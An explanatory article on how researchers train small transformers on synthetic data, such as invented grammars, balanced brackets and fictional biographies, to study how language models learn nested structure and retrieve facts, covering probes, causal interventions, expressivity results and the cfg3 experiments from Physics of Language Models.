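# How language models learn hierarchical structure and store and retrieve facts

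## Why researchers train language models on artificial data

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each word is to come next. Companies train the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. The models learn many facts from this text, as well as grammar, including clauses nested inside clauses. It is hard to study how they learn these things from web text, because nobody knows everything the text contains. Some researchers therefore train small models on data they generate themselves, such as sentences from an invented grammar or biographies of fictional people. Because they wrote the rules that generate the data, they know exactly what there was to learn and can compare it with the model's output and with the numbers inside the model.

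### Prediction, loss and the transformer

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. During training, the model receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. The training procedure averages the loss over many tokens, shifts the model's parameters (its trainable numbers, or weights) slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

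A model's average loss on fresh text cannot reach zero, because some tokens are unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about the source. Entropy measures this unpredictability. If a source produces token x with probability p(x), its entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin with two heads. A model's expected loss equals the entropy of the source plus a nonnegative penalty for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Nobody knows the entropy of web text, so researchers can't tell from a model's loss how much it still has to learn. They can calculate the entropy of artificial data when they wrote the program that generates it.

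Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token position, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. The smallest model in the GPT-2 family, a favourite for this research, has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and about 124 million parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, write the work of one layer as two additions:

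h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. Several attention heads work in parallel, each multiplying every hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at the others, divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at the querying position. In "Anya was born in Princeton. She", a head could carry information about Anya to the position of "She" this way.

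The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function and the middle vector is usually much longer than h. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities.

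GPT models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the model can write text from left to right. BERT, Google's 2018 model, is an encoder. Its attention runs in both directions, and it is trained to fill in hidden tokens. Developers usually train either type on a large general corpus (pretraining), then for a shorter time on examples of a particular task, such as questions with their answers (fine-tuning).

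### What a right answer proves

A model trained on web text will probably output Hodgenville, Kentucky, when asked where Abraham Lincoln was born. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of experiments on artificial data, point out that the model could produce this output in two ways. It may have stored the birthplace while training on a biography, then retrieved it to answer a question that never appeared in its training data. Or the training data may have contained both the question and its answer, and the model is reproducing that text. Only the first is knowledge extraction, the ability to answer a question about a fact that appeared in another form in the model's training data.

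Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that deleting such questions from the data and training again would settle the matter. A filter might miss "Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?", or the original question in French or broken English. Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because a model can complete the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail when asked for the same fact in a question. The failure might mean that the fact is missing, or that it is stored in a form that the model cannot use to answer the question.

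Commercial chatbots make the inference even harder. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note that web search, hidden instructions and filters may stand between the language model and the user, so nobody outside the company can attribute an answer to the model itself. Downloadable weights remove that problem, but the training and test data may still overlap, which Michaelov and colleagues consider a substantial confound wherever the extent of the overlap is unknown.

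A middle route is to keep natural text but label it thoroughly. Searching a corpus for the string "Buffalo Bills" will miss passages that call the football team "Buffalo" or just "the team". For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) therefore used software to link such mentions to the right entity throughout English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, and trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the result. They can look up the steps at which a model was trained on text mentioning a given person or team. But Wikipedia's editors still determine how often a fact appears, how it is worded and what appears near it. These tend to vary together, since a famous person presumably gets more mentions and more varied ones. To separate their effects, researchers need to change one while holding the others fixed.

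Generating the data makes it easy to control what a model sees in training. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and trained models on biographies of all of them, but on questions about only half. The models saw no questions about the other half in training, so accuracy well above guessing on those people has to come from the biographies. The researchers could then rerun the experiment and change only one thing, such as using more wordings per biography. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), which studies the order in which models learn, gives much the same reason for using artificial data. It kept the task, tokenizer, model and optimizer fixed and changed only the mix of easier and harder arithmetic problems, which it considers difficult to do with natural text.

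### A grammar and a fact

Barkeshli (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI*, describes the ideal as data of tunable complexity that still captures the basic structure of real data. For nested structure the usual choice is a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol by a sequence of symbols. Here is a complete one:

1. Phrase → Adj Phrase
2. Phrase → Phrase and Phrase
3. Phrase → men
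4. Phrase → women
5. Adj → old

"Phrase" and "Adj" are nonterminals, symbols that name a kind of phrase and never appear in a finished sentence. The lower-case words are tokens. "Context-free" means that a rule may replace its symbol whatever stands on either side. Starting from "Phrase" and applying rules 1, 5, 2, 3 and 4 in turn gives:

Phrase ⇒ Adj Phrase ⇒ old Phrase ⇒ old Phrase and Phrase ⇒ old men and Phrase ⇒ old men and women

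The parse tree records which rule produced which part. Written in brackets, this one is [old [men and women]], and everyone is old. Applying rule 2 first produces the same four words but a different tree, [[old men] and women], in which the women may be any age.

A grammar can generate training data once its rules have probabilities. Suppose "Phrase" is replaced by rules 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Both trees use each rule exactly once, so each has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0036, and the string has probability 0.0072. No amount of this data could show which tree the generator used for a given occurrence of the string, but the probabilities of the next token can be calculated exactly. After the words "old men", the text ends with probability 0.64 and continues with "and" with probability 0.36. The entropy of this distribution, about 0.94 bits, is the lowest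 average loss any model can achieve at this point on fresh samples.

Listing every tree is impractical for long strings, so the standard algorithms use dynamic programming, which solves short spans first, stores the answers and combines them into answers for longer spans. Testing whether a transformer learns to do anything similar through next-token prediction requires harder grammars than this one, such as the cfg3 family that Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1, designed to be long and highly ambiguous.

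Facts need a simpler setup. A fact is a triple of entity, attribute and value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), an example from Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3. An invented biography might contain (Anya Forger, birth city, Princeton). The generator in the 2023 experiment drew birth dates uniformly from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, or 67,200 possibilities. Because the date is independent of the person's name, a model that hasn't stored the fact can't have an average loss over the whole date below log₂ 67,200, about 16 bits. Once the model has stored the fact, the loss can fall close to zero.

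### Probes and interventions

A model's correct output doesn't show how the model produced it. The first tool for finding out is the linear probe. A researcher runs many texts through a trained model, saves the hidden states of one layer, and labels each one, for example by whether a phrase ends at that token. A simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), then learns to predict the label from the hidden state h while the model's weights stay frozen. Artificial data suits this well because the generator supplies a correct label for every token. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probing with natural language is limited to existing annotated datasets, which are often only in English.

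A probe's accuracy, such as the 87.8% in Belinkov's example, has to be compared with a baseline to judge whether it is high or low. One baseline is the probe's accuracy on the same network before training. Several studies have found that probes recover a good deal from an untrained network, whose random weights still mix the input into the hidden states. Another baseline, from Hewitt and Liang, is the probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels that it could only memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Linear probes tend to be more selective than more elaborate probes, which is a reason to prefer them.

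Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still recover the property from the hidden states. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the usual view that a negative result is weak evidence of absence, because the property may be in another layer or in a form that no linear classifier can detect.

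To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and watch the output, which is a causal intervention. One version, amnesic probing, takes the direction w that a probe has found and removes it from the hidden state:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of the network then runs on h̃. If performance on the task drops, the removed component contributed to it. When Elazar and colleagues tried this on a language model, removing properties that were easy to detect with a probe did not always cause a large drop, so a successful probe is not enough to show that the model uses a property for the task.

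Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher could run a model on "Anya Forger was born in", save the hidden state at the last token of her name, and insert it at the corresponding place while the model processes the same sentence about somebody else. If the output changes to Princeton, Anya's birthplace, the copied state carried information about where she was born that the later layers use.

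Barez and colleagues warn that if an intervention on a component leaves the output unchanged, this does not show that the component was unused, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Removal can also be incomplete or damage other information, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes ways to score how thorough and how precise an intervention is.

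### Whether the results carry over

A standing objection to this method is that results from a model with 100 million parameters, trained on one grammar or one type of biography, may not hold for a far larger model trained on the web. A model trained only on sentences from a grammar has nothing else to learn, while a model trained on web text must learn grammar along with everything else, and rough shortcuts may work well enough. The objection applies more to negative findings than to positive ones. If a small transformer learns deeply nested sentences, the architecture is capable of it, but if one fails to retrieve a fact, the failure may be due to its size or training recipe.

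Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, tested whether a finding from artificial data holds for larger models trained on web text. Experiments with artificial tasks on models below 100 million parameters had led him to add Canon layers, which mix each token's hidden state with those of the three tokens before it. He then trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of web text. In all four settings that compared ordinary transformers, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. An earlier comparison on web text, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, had mostly failed to show this difference. A single 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000, and Allen-Zhu estimates that a run on artificial data costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large runs.

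This is good evidence that small artificial tasks can predict which architecture will do better. However, it comes from the inventor of the method, and it does not show that a mechanism found in a grammar-trained model also exists in a web-trained one. The large runs also showed that models don't always learn from the web what they can learn from suitable examples. None of the models reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about birth years stated in the prompt, though transformers readily learn multi-step retrieval when artificial data supplies examples of it.

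A more ambitious use of artificial data is to train a model on it before natural text, so that the model learns the text better. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), researchers first trained models on sequences from grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. They reported up to 6% lower perplexity on later text (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which expresses it as a number of equally likely choices). In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues reproduced a gain of 5.4% under the original settings. When they changed how the network's initial weights were drawn, models trained with and without the artificial data both improved, but those trained only on natural text improved more, and the gap closed.

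Stern and colleagues then tested bracket languages, cellular automata and other material as training data for models of up to 881 million parameters, keeping total computation fixed. Training on natural text alone always did at least as well on held-out text. Artificial data helped when it was used for extra training in addition to 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

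These findings are a reason for caution in interpreting experiments that use artificial data as a measuring instrument. One published effect disappeared when the starting weights were changed, and few experiments vary them. The models also gradually lost what they had learned from artificial data once training on natural text began. The findings do not refute such experiments, however, because the experiments do not depend on making a better model of English.

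## Matching brackets: what transformers can represent and what attention patterns prove

Balanced brackets are about the simplest example of nested structure. The Dyck language with k types of bracket, Dyck(k), contains every string in which each opening bracket is paired with a later closing bracket of the same type, no bracket is left over, and no two pairs cross. With round and square brackets, "[()]" belongs to Dyck(2) and "([)]" does not. A context-free grammar for Dyck(2) needs only three rules: S → (S)S, S → [S]S, and S → ε, where ε is the empty string. Brackets are also a good stand-in for nesting in general, because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language can be built from a Dyck language with enough bracket types by keeping only the strings that some finite-state machine accepts and then renaming or deleting symbols.

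The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Dyck(k, D) contains only the balanced strings whose depth never exceeds D. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) argues that this bounded version models natural language better, because people rarely nest clauses deeply.

The usual way to read such a string is with a stack, a list that changes only at one end. The program adds each opening bracket to the end and removes the last entry when its partner arrives. This is the stack for "()[([])]", a string of Dyck(2, 3):

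| Step | Token | Stack afterwards | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | ( | an opening bracket or ) |
| 2 | ) | empty | an opening bracket or the end |
| 3 | [ | [ | an opening bracket or ] |
| 4 | ( | [ ( | an opening bracket or ) |
| 5 | [ | [ ( [ | only ], because the depth is 3 |
| 6 | ] | [ ( | an opening bracket or ) |
| 7 | ) | [ | an opening bracket or ] |
| 8 | ] | empty | an opening bracket or the end |

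After step 6, the only valid closing bracket is a round one, which matches the one opened at step 4. The square pair in between doesn't affect this. A transformer has no stack, so it must compute the type of the last unmatched bracket from the hidden states of earlier tokens.

With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, so a machine with 15 states can follow a valid string of any length. Without a limit on depth, no finite number of states is enough.

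### Limits and constructions

Theorists study two tasks, recognition and generation. A recogniser reads a whole string and outputs whether it belongs to the language. A generator outputs probabilities for the next token at every position, as a language model does.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that transformers of fixed size fail at both tasks when strings grow long enough and nesting depth is unlimited. The result for recognisers assumes hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. In a long string, some tokens can be fixed so that the heads attend to them, leaving the output dependent on at most c of the unfixed tokens, where c doesn't grow with the string's length. Changing one of the other unfixed brackets can unbalance the string without changing the output, so the transformer must get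 some strings wrong, even with a single bracket type.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads positive weights over all positions. If every attention score lies between −A and A, the largest weight that one of n tokens can receive is

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)).

The attention weight on any one token shrinks towards zero as the input length n grows, and Hahn shows that changing one earlier token then changes the final hidden state by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Suppose two long prefixes differ only in whether the last unmatched bracket is round or square. They need different closing brackets, but their hidden states are almost identical, so a smooth output function assigns them almost the same probabilities. In the limit, the model chooses the bracket type no better than chance, which adds about one bit to its loss each time.

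The proof holds the number of layers, the number of heads and the size of the weights fixed while n grows. It also limits only the loss, since a tiny difference between two hidden states could still be enough to make the output correct. The limit may matter only for very long inputs. With A = 5, one token can still receive 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, though only about 2% among a million. Hahn points out that for any maximum length there is a transformer that handles every shorter string perfectly.

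Transformers can handle nested brackets when the depth is bounded. Yao and colleagues constructed a hard-attention transformer with D + 1 layers that recognises Dyck(k, D), and a soft-attention one with only two layers that generates it. Hahn's hard-attention argument doesn't apply here, because D + 1 opening brackets in a row already make a string invalid, so the tokens the model attends to may be enough to determine whether it is valid.

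In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed transformers that predict valid next tokens for grammars that go beyond brackets. In these grammars, no symbol can contain itself, every parse tree has the same height d, and all the rules for a given nonterminal have the same length. The number of layers in the transformers grows in proportion to d. Lower layers identify small phrases and higher layers combine them. Each nonterminal lies in a linear subspace of the hidden state, where a linear probe could find it.

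The number of neurons grows with the square of the number of rules and in proportion to the number of tree shapes. If the root has three children and every other nonterminal can have either two or three, there are 1,728 shapes at height 3 and about 6.6 billion at height 4. Nandakumar and colleagues set the attention weights in this construction by hand to depend only on position. They show that this many layers is enough, but not that fewer would fail.

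For context-free languages in general, a fixed number of layers is probably too few. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, explain that fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise all of them unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. They therefore allow two extra resources. Looping runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and padding adds blank tokens that serve as working memory. For a string of N tokens, these amounts are sufficient, up to constant factors:

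| Languages | Padding tokens | Repetitions of the looped layers |
|---|---|---|
| All context-free languages | N⁶ | log N |
| Unambiguous ones (at most one parse tree per string) | N³ | (log N)² |
| Unambiguous and linear ones (at most one nonterminal on the right of each rule) | N² | log N |

The method is a parallel form of dynamic programming. It repeatedly cuts the parse tree into pieces of at most about half the size, so the number of repetitions grows only logarithmically. A cut can leave a phrase with a gap in it. Four positions mark where the phrase and the gap begin and end, so there are about N⁴ such pieces. Each piece can be cut further in about N² ways, so the method needs about N⁶ padding tokens. For a 100-token input, that is a trillion, compared with a million for an unambiguous language.

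Jerad and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can recognise Dyck(k) for any k, provided that its arithmetic precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Hahn's theorems don't rule this out, because the theorem about recognisers assumes that each attention head reads a single position, and the theorem about soft attention concerns loss.

Transformers can do much less when precision is fixed as well. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, studied fixed-precision transformers that combine heads reading all earlier tokens with heads reading a short window. The logic that describes these models can define the balanced strings of a single bracket type up to depth 1 but not up to depth 2. Whether transformers can handle nesting therefore depends on the assumptions made about precision, attention and depth.

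### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach them. Jerad and colleagues trained ordinary fixed-depth transformers to classify strings and reported the best of five runs for each language. The best run reached 83% on Dyck(2), which such a model can represent. Even for the language of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, the best run reached only 90%.

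Adding looping and padding raised the Dyck(2) figure to 87%. The largest gain, from 67% to 75%, came on a task that involves evaluating logical formulas with each operator written after its operands. If the same conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for that task. The theory was therefore some guide to where extra depth would help, but a poor guide to the accuracy that training would reach.

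Yao and colleagues had better results from training. Their networks learned bounded Dyck languages and kept near-perfect accuracy on strings longer than those in the training data. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Jerad and colleagues put no limit on depth.

### Many attention patterns, one language

A successful model might imitate the stack. At each closing bracket, a head would put its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, which determines what may close next. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found this kind of attention in the second layer of trained models.

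Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether such a pattern is necessary. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one component at a time, such as one attention map. They analysed two-layer transformers on bounded Dyck languages and simplified the first layer so that its output for each token depends only on the token's type and depth. In the second layer, each earlier token contributes its value vector v multiplied by e^s, where s is its attention score. The model adds up the contributions, and layer normalisation then rescales the result to a standard length. Wen and colleagues proved that for perfect prediction at every length, the two brackets of each matched pair must cancel:

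e^(s_open) v_open + e^(s_close) v_close = 0

Their proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into a string, which doesn't change the correct closing bracket. If the contributions of the two brackets in each pair didn't fully cancel, enough copies would outweigh the contribution of the unmatched bracket, and the model could no longer identify it. They also proved that a model whose attention scores allow this cancellation can predict perfectly, given suitable value vectors and a large enough feed-forward layer.

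The condition restricts how the two brackets of a pair relate to each other and leaves the rest of the attention pattern free, so infinitely many patterns are optimal. One of them is completely uniform, with equal weight on every token. To see how that can work, let r and s stand for the directions assigned to round and square brackets, with a number for the depth of the pair. An opening bracket contributes its direction and a closing bracket contributes the negative of it. After step 6 of the example, the sum is

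r1 − r1 + s1 + r2 + s3 − s3 = s1 + r2.

The remaining terms are exactly the stack, a square bracket at depth 1 and a round one at depth 2. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward layer can select r2 and predict a round closing bracket. Averaging over a long string makes this sum very small, which is the effect behind Hahn's soft-attention theorem. Layer normalisation, which Hahn's model of the transformer leaves out, scales the sum back up. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the other weights, the models exceeded 99% accuracy.

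To test whether training still favours the stack pattern, Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head on strings of Dyck(2, 4) shorter than 28 tokens. All reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting a closing bracket, but most of their attention maps did not show the stack pattern. To measure how much the maps varied, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and added up the squared differences between the maps for one 16-bracket string. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights.

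These figures probably overstate how much the models' methods differed. The measure counts all differences in attention equally, even at tokens whose contributions cancel, so two models could have very different attention maps and both work by cancellation. The variation also depends on the design. It fell to 0.24 in one version with the simplified first layer, but changing the learning rate or how that layer represented type and depth still produced very different maps.

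Wen and colleagues have a similar result for individual weight matrices. For any one matrix in a sufficiently large network with random weights, there are, with high probability, two ways to prune the network (set some of its weights to zero) that leave that matrix identical in both versions, while the two whole networks closely approximate two different transformers. So it's impossible to tell from that matrix alone which function the network computes. This objection is weaker in practice than the one about attention, because it concerns what is possible by pruning random networks, which is not how models are trained.

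### Whether probes and interventions escape the argument

Wen and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict attempts to trace a circuit, the set of components that together produce a model's output. The bracket example shows why, and also why a probe alone can't show how a network computes its answer. In a network with uniform attention, the sum after step 7 is s1, and a linear probe could read the unmatched square bracket from this vector even though the attention map is flat. But the same probe would also succeed on a network that attends to the stack, since any model that predicts the right closing bracket must have its type available by the last layer.

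A researcher can distinguish them by deleting what the round closing bracket at step 2 contributes to the attention output at step 7. In the uniform network, the opening bracket at step 1 is then no longer cancelled, so the sum becomes r1 + s1 and two bracket types appear to be open at depth 1. In the stack-like network, all the weight is on step 3, so the deletion has no effect. A trained network would presumably give a messier result than these idealised ones, but the test does not depend on what the attention map looks like.

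Interventions also help when an attention map is easy to read but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained four-layer models that copied bracket strings with over 96% accuracy, and found heads that attended only to closing brackets. That pattern is unrelated to copying, which the model can do by passing each token's hidden state directly up through the layers.

Switching heads off also has problems. Wen and colleagues describe a study of natural-language models in which the heads that did the most damage when disabled mostly had no readable pattern. In another study, researchers removed heads gradually while the rest of the model kept training, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first study measured what a head does while the others stay fixed, and the second measured which heads a model needs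 once the others have adapted.

The non-uniqueness result makes it risky to generalize from one trained model to how transformers process brackets. A well-supported account of one network may fail for another with the same design but different starting weights, so the interventions have to be repeated across training runs. It is safer to look for properties that every good solution must share, such as the cancellation of matched pairs. Wen and colleagues tested this property by adding a training penalty for changes in the model's predictions when balanced brackets were placed before a string. Models trained without the penalty were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 tokens than on short ones. The penalty reduced the leftover contributions from matched pairs and improved accuracy on the long strings.

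## A GPT-2 trained on ambiguous context-free grammars

In a string of brackets, each closing bracket pairs with the last unmatched opening one, so a reader never has to revise an earlier decision. In other grammars, the tokens read so far may fit several phrases, and only later tokens show which one is right. In Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), Allen-Zhu and Li wrote grammars in which this happens constantly and trained GPT-2 models on strings from them. They then looked inside the models for signs of dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing such strings.

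### The cfg3 grammars

All grammars in the cfg3 family have seven levels, with a single root symbol at level 1 and the tokens at level 7. In the five hard ones, each level below the root has three symbols of its own, so the strings contain only the tokens 1, 2 and 3. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, and a symbol's rules are all equally likely. After six rounds of replacement, a string has between 2⁶ = 64 and 3⁶ = 729 tokens.

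The easiest of the five, cfg3b, has two rules per symbol, and no rule puts the same symbol twice in a row. The hardest, cfg3f, has three or four rules per symbol, no such restriction, and a median string length of 247 tokens. These are some of its rules from the bottom two levels:

| Symbol | Level | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1 2, or 3 1 1, or 3 3 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 1, or 3 3, or 1 2 1 |
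| 11 | 5 | 8 8, and two others |
| 12 | 5 | 9 8, or 8 8 9, and one other |

The strings 3 3 1 2 and 3 3 1 1 2 begin with the same three tokens. In the shorter string, 3 3 is a 9 and 1 2 is an 8, and together they make a 12. In the longer one, 3 3 1 and 1 2 are both 8s, and together they make an 11.

A greedy parser commits to a phrase as soon as it finds one and never goes back. If it always takes the shortest phrase, it splits the longer string into 3 3 and 1 1 and has a 2 left over. If it always takes the longest phrase, it takes 3 3 1 from the shorter string and again has a 2 left over. The same problem occurs one level up, where 8 8 may be a complete 11 or the beginning of a 12, and so on up to the root. But a complete cfg3 string nearly always has only one parse tree.

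English is much easier in this respect. Allen-Zhu and Li derived a grammar of word classes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with parse trees, and dropped the rarest rules. Its strings average 28 tokens, and neighbouring word classes often show which kind of phrase they belong to. For instance, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase. A transformer with 135,000 parameters produced valid strings from this grammar about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million reached 99%. Models this small could not learn cfg3f.

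### The recurrence on five tokens

Dynamic programming avoids early commitment by recording every phrase that each stretch of tokens could form. Allen-Zhu and Li write DP(i, j, a) = 1 if symbol a can generate the tokens from position i + 1 to position j, and 0 otherwise. For a rule a → b c, the recurrence is:

DP(i, j, a) = 1 if, for some k between i and j, DP(i, k, b) = 1 and DP(k, j, c) = 1.

A rule with three symbols on the right needs two cut points instead of one. For the string 3 3 1 1 2, these are all the phrases the algorithm finds:

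| Entry equal to 1 | Tokens covered | Rule | In the final tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP(0, 2, 9) | 3 3 | 9 → 3 3 | no |
| DP(0, 3, 8) | 3 3 1 | 8 → 3 3 1 | yes |
| DP(1, 4, 8) | 3 1 1 | 8 → 3 1 1 | no |
| DP(2, 4, 9) | 1 1 | 9 → 1 1 | no |
| DP(3, 5, 8) | 1 2 | 8 → 1 2 | yes |
| DP(0, 5, 11) | 3 3 1 1 2 | 11 → 8 8 | yes |

The last entry comes from the second and fifth, with the cut at k = 3. The other three entries don't combine with anything to cover the whole string. The program can reuse each stored answer in many larger phrases, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. For a string of n tokens, the computation grows as n⁴ if the program applies three-symbol rules directly, and as n³ if it first uses extra symbols to split them into two-symbol rules.

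Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries on the actual parse tree the backbone. Checking those entries is enough to certify that a string is valid, and every version of the algorithm has to compute them, whatever order it processes the string in.

### What the models produced

The models had the shape of the smallest GPT-2 but only 86 million parameters, because a vocabulary of three tokens needs almost no embedding weights. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings and received no information about the trees.

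Allen-Zhu and Li compared five kinds of attention. The original GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's vector. Relative attention adds learned terms for the distance between two tokens to the attention score. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that their dot product reflects the distance. The other two were deliberately weak. A position-only model computes its attention weights from distance alone. A uniform model learns no attention pattern, and its eight heads average over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens.

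The KL divergence is the average extra loss per token that results from using the model's probabilities instead of the grammar's true ones, and zero would be perfect:

| Attention | cfg3b | cfg3h | cfg3f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.00008 | 0.00078 | 0.00455 |
| Relative | 0.00011 | 0.00023 | 0.00043 |
| Rotary | 0.00009 | 0.00023 | 0.00060 |
| Position-only | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | 0.00093 |
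| Uniform | 0.00004 | 0.00036 | 0.00112 |

On cfg3f, the absolute model's extra loss totals between one and two bits over a string of 250 tokens, and the relative model's totals less than a fifth of a bit. The strings have about 268 bits of entropy, so all five models came close to the true distribution.

Generating valid strings is a stricter test, because one wrong token out of hundreds can make a string invalid. Allen-Zhu and Li had the models write strings from scratch and continue new strings from their first 50 tokens, then checked the results with dynamic programming. The models usually produced valid strings, but the absolute model did not learn the two hardest grammars well.

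A model could also score well by repeating a few strings it had memorised. To rule this out, the researchers drew 20,000 valid strings from each model and looked for repeated sequences of symbols partway down the trees. For cfg3f they found no repeats between the root and level 5. A sample of 20,000 contains about 200 million pairs, so some would have matched if the model could produce far fewer than 200 million sequences. The researchers estimate that the models can produce at least 400 million of these sequences, more than the number of parameters in the models.

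The uniform model beat the original GPT-2 on the hardest grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention surprisingly effective and say that it led them to the Canon layers of their later work. The original model probably struggled because the same phrase can start anywhere in the 512-token window. A model with absolute positions has to learn to compute distances from pairs of position vectors, while the other four models have distance built into their attention.

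Some of the uniform model's advantage may come from its size, however, because its hidden states had 1,024 numbers instead of 768. It also did worse than the original model in some variants of the task. In these variants, each token of an easier grammar, cfg3i, stood for a class of words, much as "noun" does, and the model saw only the words. With 300 words in classes that did not overlap, and some words more frequent than others, the original model wrote valid strings without a prompt 100% of the time and the uniform model 89.5%. With 90 words in overlapping classes, and all words in a class equally likely, the original model scored 73% and the relative model 98%.

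Allen-Zhu and Li say both weak models do much worse than ordinary transformers on natural text. These models are useful here because they show how much of the grammar a model can learn when its attention can't respond to the tokens.

### Reading the tree from hidden states

A model that parsed its input would have to represent the phrases somewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict, for every token at every level from 2 to 6, the symbol of the phrase that contains the token and whether that phrase ends at that token.

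An ordinary linear probe reads a single hidden state, which cannot be enough for all tokens. At the first token of a string, a left-to-right model has seen nothing of the phrases that the token begins. The probe therefore takes a weighted sum over the last layer's hidden states at all positions:

G_i(x) = Σ_r Σ_k w_(r,i→k) f_r(E_k(x))

Here E_k(x) is the hidden state at position k, each f_r is a linear function, and the weights w depend only on the positions i and k. The prediction is still a linear function of the hidden states, but this is a much bigger probe than usual, with 16 such functions spread over hundreds of positions, so the comparison with an untrained network matters all the more. These are the accuracies in per cent for phrase symbols in cfg3f:

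| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Rotary | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Uniform | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The gap between the trained and untrained networks is large at every level. The untrained network's accuracy rises again near the root, partly because symbols there are easier to guess from position alone. Three of the four rules for the root of cfg3f begin with the same level-2 symbol, so a probe that always guesses that symbol for the opening tokens is right three times out of four.

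Raw accuracy overstates how well the probes find phrase ends. At level 2, the rotary model's probe is 99.8% accurate, but the untrained network's is 99.4% accurate, because a string has only two or three level-2 phrases and almost no token ends one. Level 5 is more informative, with accuracies of 98.8% for the rotary model and 85.6% for the untrained network.

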